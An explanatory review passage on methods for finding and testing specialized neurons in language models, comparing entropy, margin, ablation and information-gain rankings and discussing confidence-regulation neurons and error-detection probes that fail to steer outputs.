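Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less. Frequency behaved like mean activation in the audit of rows. In two models, removing the neurons selected by frequency affected every emotion. Mean difference and margin selected neurons whose removal mostly affected one emotion.

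Entropy and margin can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose neuron A is active on 70% of tokens for anger and 50% for each of three other emotions, while neuron B is active on 6% for anger and 1% for each of the others. LAPE is 1.37 for A, close to the maximum of 1.39, and 1.00 for B, so choosing the neuron with the lower LAPE selects B unless an activity threshold excludes it. The margin is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, so choosing the neuron with the larger margin selects A. Removing A is likely to have a larger effect because B is rarely active.

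The damage may occur because the models give an emotion as an answer less often, even though they can still recognize it. A model that becomes less likely to answer "angry" will do worse on angry speech and slightly better on everything else, which is roughly the pattern for the margin score.

In an earlier study, *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for 25 cultural groups in models that answer questions about pictures. They removed the top 1% of neurons for each culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the neurons chosen by the margin score lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on their own culture and 0.6 points on others, and a second model behaved similarly. In the third model, LLaVA, removing the neurons chosen by the margin score had a much weaker effect on their own culture (1.4 points, against 0.6 on others),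 while removing those chosen by LAPE lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on every culture.

LAPE's lack of specificity here may be partly due to how the researchers adapted it. They kept up to five times as many low-entropy neurons as they needed, then chose those most active on each culture. They didn't take activity on other cultures into account in that last step, so they could easily have chosen many of the same neurons for every culture.

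### Neurons that matter on every kind of text

Apart from frequency, these statistics measure differences between classes, so a neuron that matters equally for all classes scores low. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B whose estimated effect on the prediction was among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They call these neurons "always on", although the definition is based on this effect and not on how active the neurons are. They left these neurons out of the groups and kept them intact whenever they tested whether a group was sufficient, so the tests don't show what the 17 neurons do or how badly the model would perform without them.

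Researchers know more about two kinds of neuron that adjust a model's confidence, both described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024). The first kind, entropy neurons, have unusually large weights but write mostly in directions of the residual stream that don't directly affect the logits. They instead make the residual stream larger, so normalization shrinks all the logits and the prediction becomes less certain.

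Suppose an entropy neuron doubles the size of the stream, and the two leading tokens then have logits of 2 and 1. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the first token has a probability of 73%. Without the neuron, the logits are 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 88%. The top prediction stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The KL divergence is about 0.08, below the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues require of a group.

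Several other methods would also overlook such a neuron. Its output vector hardly promotes any tokens, so the ones it seems to promote mean little. The version of relevance propagation that Arora and colleagues used holds normalization fixed, so it would give an entropy neuron in the last layer a score close to zero.

The neuron's weights do reveal it. Stolfo and colleagues calculate what fraction of the output vector's length lies in the ignored directions:

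ρ = (length of the part of *w* in those directions) / (length of *w*)

Here *w* is the output vector. The neurons with the highest ρ had the largest effects through normalization in GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B.

The second kind, token frequency neurons, change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the factor is 0.5, a token's logit rises by 2.3 more than that of a token a hundredth as common. A positive factor pushes the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context doesn't help, and a negative factor pushes it away from them.

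These neurons could still be clearly tuned to something that labels for language or topic don't capture. For example, entropy neurons help manage the model's confidence when a text repeats an earlier passage. A researcher would have to label the repetitions to notice this tuning.

### The most informative neuron and the most necessary one

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared ablation with information gain, another name for mutual information. They gave five models a record containing a website's name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. Using ablation and further checks, they narrowed the search to between one and nine attention heads per model. They then ranked the entries of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons, in two ways. One ranking used the fall in the log probability of the right answer when they zeroed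 an entry. The other used how well the entry's activity, sorted into eight bins, distinguished these prompts from simple sums.

They also built a detector from the neuron ranked highest by ablation and tested it on an independent set of records. The table gives the detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

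| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Different, same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Different, same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Different, same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two methods agreed on the top neuron in only one model. Some disagreement is expected because questions about a record are easy to tell from sums, so several neurons may separate the two perfectly. Those neurons would all have the maximum information gain of 1 bit, and their order would be arbitrary. Comparing the full rankings would better show how much the methods differ.

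On new data, detectors that used the whole heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971, while three of the five single-neuron detectors did worse than guessing. The ablation results could still be right, because a model may need a neuron to copy an address even if the neuron's activity is a poor sign that copying is happening.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing the neurons that predict a model's mistakes would correct those mistakes. They gave about 21,000 medical questions to each of four models. A probe that read one layer as the model was about to answer predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. Neurons chosen for their individual AUC were better than random ones only in small sets, mainly below about 50. With around 300 neurons, random sets did as well.

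The researchers then steered the models by changing the activity of selected neurons. This moved the output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random control neurons. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage over the controls, but some tests had little chance of detecting one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made only 89 mistakes on one question set, and the researchers tested steering on a fifth of the questions, which would include about 18 of those mistakes.

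The detection result is also weaker than it looks, because the four question sets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B got 74% of the questions wrong in one set and 5% in another. By the study's counts, a detector given only the set each question came from would have an AUC of about 0.77 for Meditron, whose probe scored 0.80. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77. In these two models, the neurons that predict errors may mostly reflect the type of question, and there is little reason to expect that changing them would correct an answer.

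Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better test of whether detection leads to control. Predicting from the question set alone would give an AUC of only 0.67, compared with the probe's 0.86, and probes trained and tested on a single set scored between 0.79 and 0.97. Steering the selected neurons still had no significant advantage on any of the four sets.
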